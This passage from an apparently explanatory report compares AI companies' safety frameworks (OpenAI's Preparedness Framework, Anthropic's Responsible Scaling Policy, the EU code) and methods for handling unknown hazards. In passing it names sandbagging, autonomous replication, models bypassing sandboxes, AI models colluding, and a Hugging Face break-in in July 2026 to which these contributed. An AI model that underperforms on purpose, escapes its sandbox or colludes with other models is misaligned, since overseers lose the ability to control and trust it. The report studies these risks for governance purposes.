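Requiring a causal path excludes real hazards whose mechanism nobody yet understands, as Kaplan and Garrick's rule for nuclear plants does. The last criterion can exclude slow-building harms while people still have time to act on them. Asbestos might have failed it in 1906, when factories could still have controlled the dust.

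OpenAI's five Research Categories cover dangers that don't meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI reviews them periodically, which is a sensible way to manage known gaps.

Persuasion was a tracked category in version 1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework but is in neither group in version 2. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. Harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, reappeared in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework, where the company calls its approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. An outside list of risks can thus bring back a hazard that a company has set aside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development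 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach than the current Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, provides for Risk Reports and external review of them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. Outside reviewers may know things the staff don't, and can question why the staff dismissed a danger.

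The reports still seem to be organised around named threats. An unofficial summary, *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, lists chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, automated AI research, autonomy and cyber risks. Even a named threat can need a better definition. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it was concerned about.

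| Provision | Class it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Research Categories | Known gaps | Dangers that nobody has proposed as a category |
| EU safety margin for errors in the assessment | Known gaps | Risks that are not on the list |
| EU use of incident reports, expert panels and public interviews | Facts known to others | People whom nobody asks |
| External review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Facts known to others, and some dismissed possibilities | Blind spots that reviewers share with the staff |
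| EU open-ended testing | Existing facts known to nobody | Behaviour unrelated to the risks already identified |
| EU monitoring after release | Things that do not yet exist | The first victims |

None of these provisions requires a company to test its reasons for dismissing a hazard. For things that do not yet exist, the rules can require only forecasts and a quick response.

### Making people show what they understand

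Traditional safety engineering relies on a human who can take over, predictable behaviour that engineers can test, and well-defined operating conditions. Rueß and Burton doubt that it can handle AI systems that act in open environments. They use "ontological" for gaps in a specification that arise because nobody can fully describe the environment, which may also change. The term covers things missing from the model and things that do not yet exist.

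Some problems come from the difficulty of the task, and others come from the AI technique. If developers understood neural networks better, there might be fewer hidden facts about a model, but they still wouldn't know what customers will build next year.

Barrett and colleagues worry that AI tools can now write a coherent safety case that nobody really understands. They propose that the person who decides on a release should state, with evidence, that she understands enough to decide. She has to understand the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the decision takes the form it does. Possible tests include explaining the argument in her own words and finding the flaw in a plausible piece of machine-written reasoning.

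She also keeps a register of what she doesn't understand. For each entry she asks how well she grasps it and whether her decision depends on it. She can leave a gap alone if her decision doesn't depend on it. Otherwise she has to close the gap, explain why she trusts someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide.

Such a register covers only gaps she is aware of, so it mainly helps with the first class. Two other parts of the method can help with gaps she is unaware of. One is a search for "pathological coherence", where an argument looks consistent because people have left out awkward facts or smoothed over a colleague's disagreement. The other is a rule that people must investigate feelings of unease. OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, and the rule would have required somebody to investigate why.

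Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the robot company and on the argument of a book that predicts human extinction from AI. They were able to apply it, and it led them to change the design of the fictional system. They did not give the comprehension tests to real decision-makers, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves decisions.

### Unimagined hazards or ignored warnings?

Given how these models are made, one could argue that unknown unknowns and future interactions are the main danger. The opposite view is that people have already identified most of the serious hazards, and the larger problem is that they don't act on what they know.

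The documents of 2025 strongly support the second view. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass safeguards such as sandboxes, the sealed environments they run in, could compromise its ability to track and reduce all other risks. The EU code listed "colluding" with other AI models as a source of risk. Both dangers contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Planning for a named hazard can also be incomplete. A critic noted in the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not specified what safeguards a Critical capability would need. OpenAI's rule was to halt further development until it had specified them.

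Supporters of the first view can answer that a long list will match almost any accident afterwards. The EU code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors as possible sources of risk. Choosing one from each group gives

14 × 10 × 13 = 1,820

combinations, and the list doesn't say which of them will cause an accident. As with "harm to the atmosphere" and CFCs, a name is of little use without a mechanism.

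This answer is effective against the view that naming a hazard is enough. It is weaker for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI's staff had seen a control fail weeks earlier and did not need to identify the right combination in advance.

The evidence favours the second view for the serious incidents known so far. It can't show which view is right about future harm, because nobody can report a hazard that everyone has missed. The first view may well be right about the number of unknowns, and it would become more plausible if companies acted on their warnings and serious surprises still kept happening.

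The judgements below are about how likely each class of unknown is to contain serious hazards from general-purpose AI. They are this report's own and are based on few cases.

| Class | Likelihood of serious hazards | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gaps | Very high | High | OpenAI calls its tiers for manipulation and most of those for loss of control exploratory |
| Facts known to others | High | Fairly high | The GPT-4o and Hugging Face cases; customers lack safety cases for the models they use |
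| Possibilities dismissed as negligible | Fairly high | Medium | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion; models outgrow the limits that made them safe |
| Existing facts known to nobody | Fairly high | Medium to low | Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident; tests give only a lower bound on abilities |
| Things that do not yet exist | Probably rising | Low | Frequent new versions and unseen products; few documented cases of harm |

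Confidence in the last row is low because evidence is lacking, which should not reassure anyone. A developer could gather the missing evidence by recording, for each serious problem found after release, whether the product or use involved existed when the developer last assessed the model.
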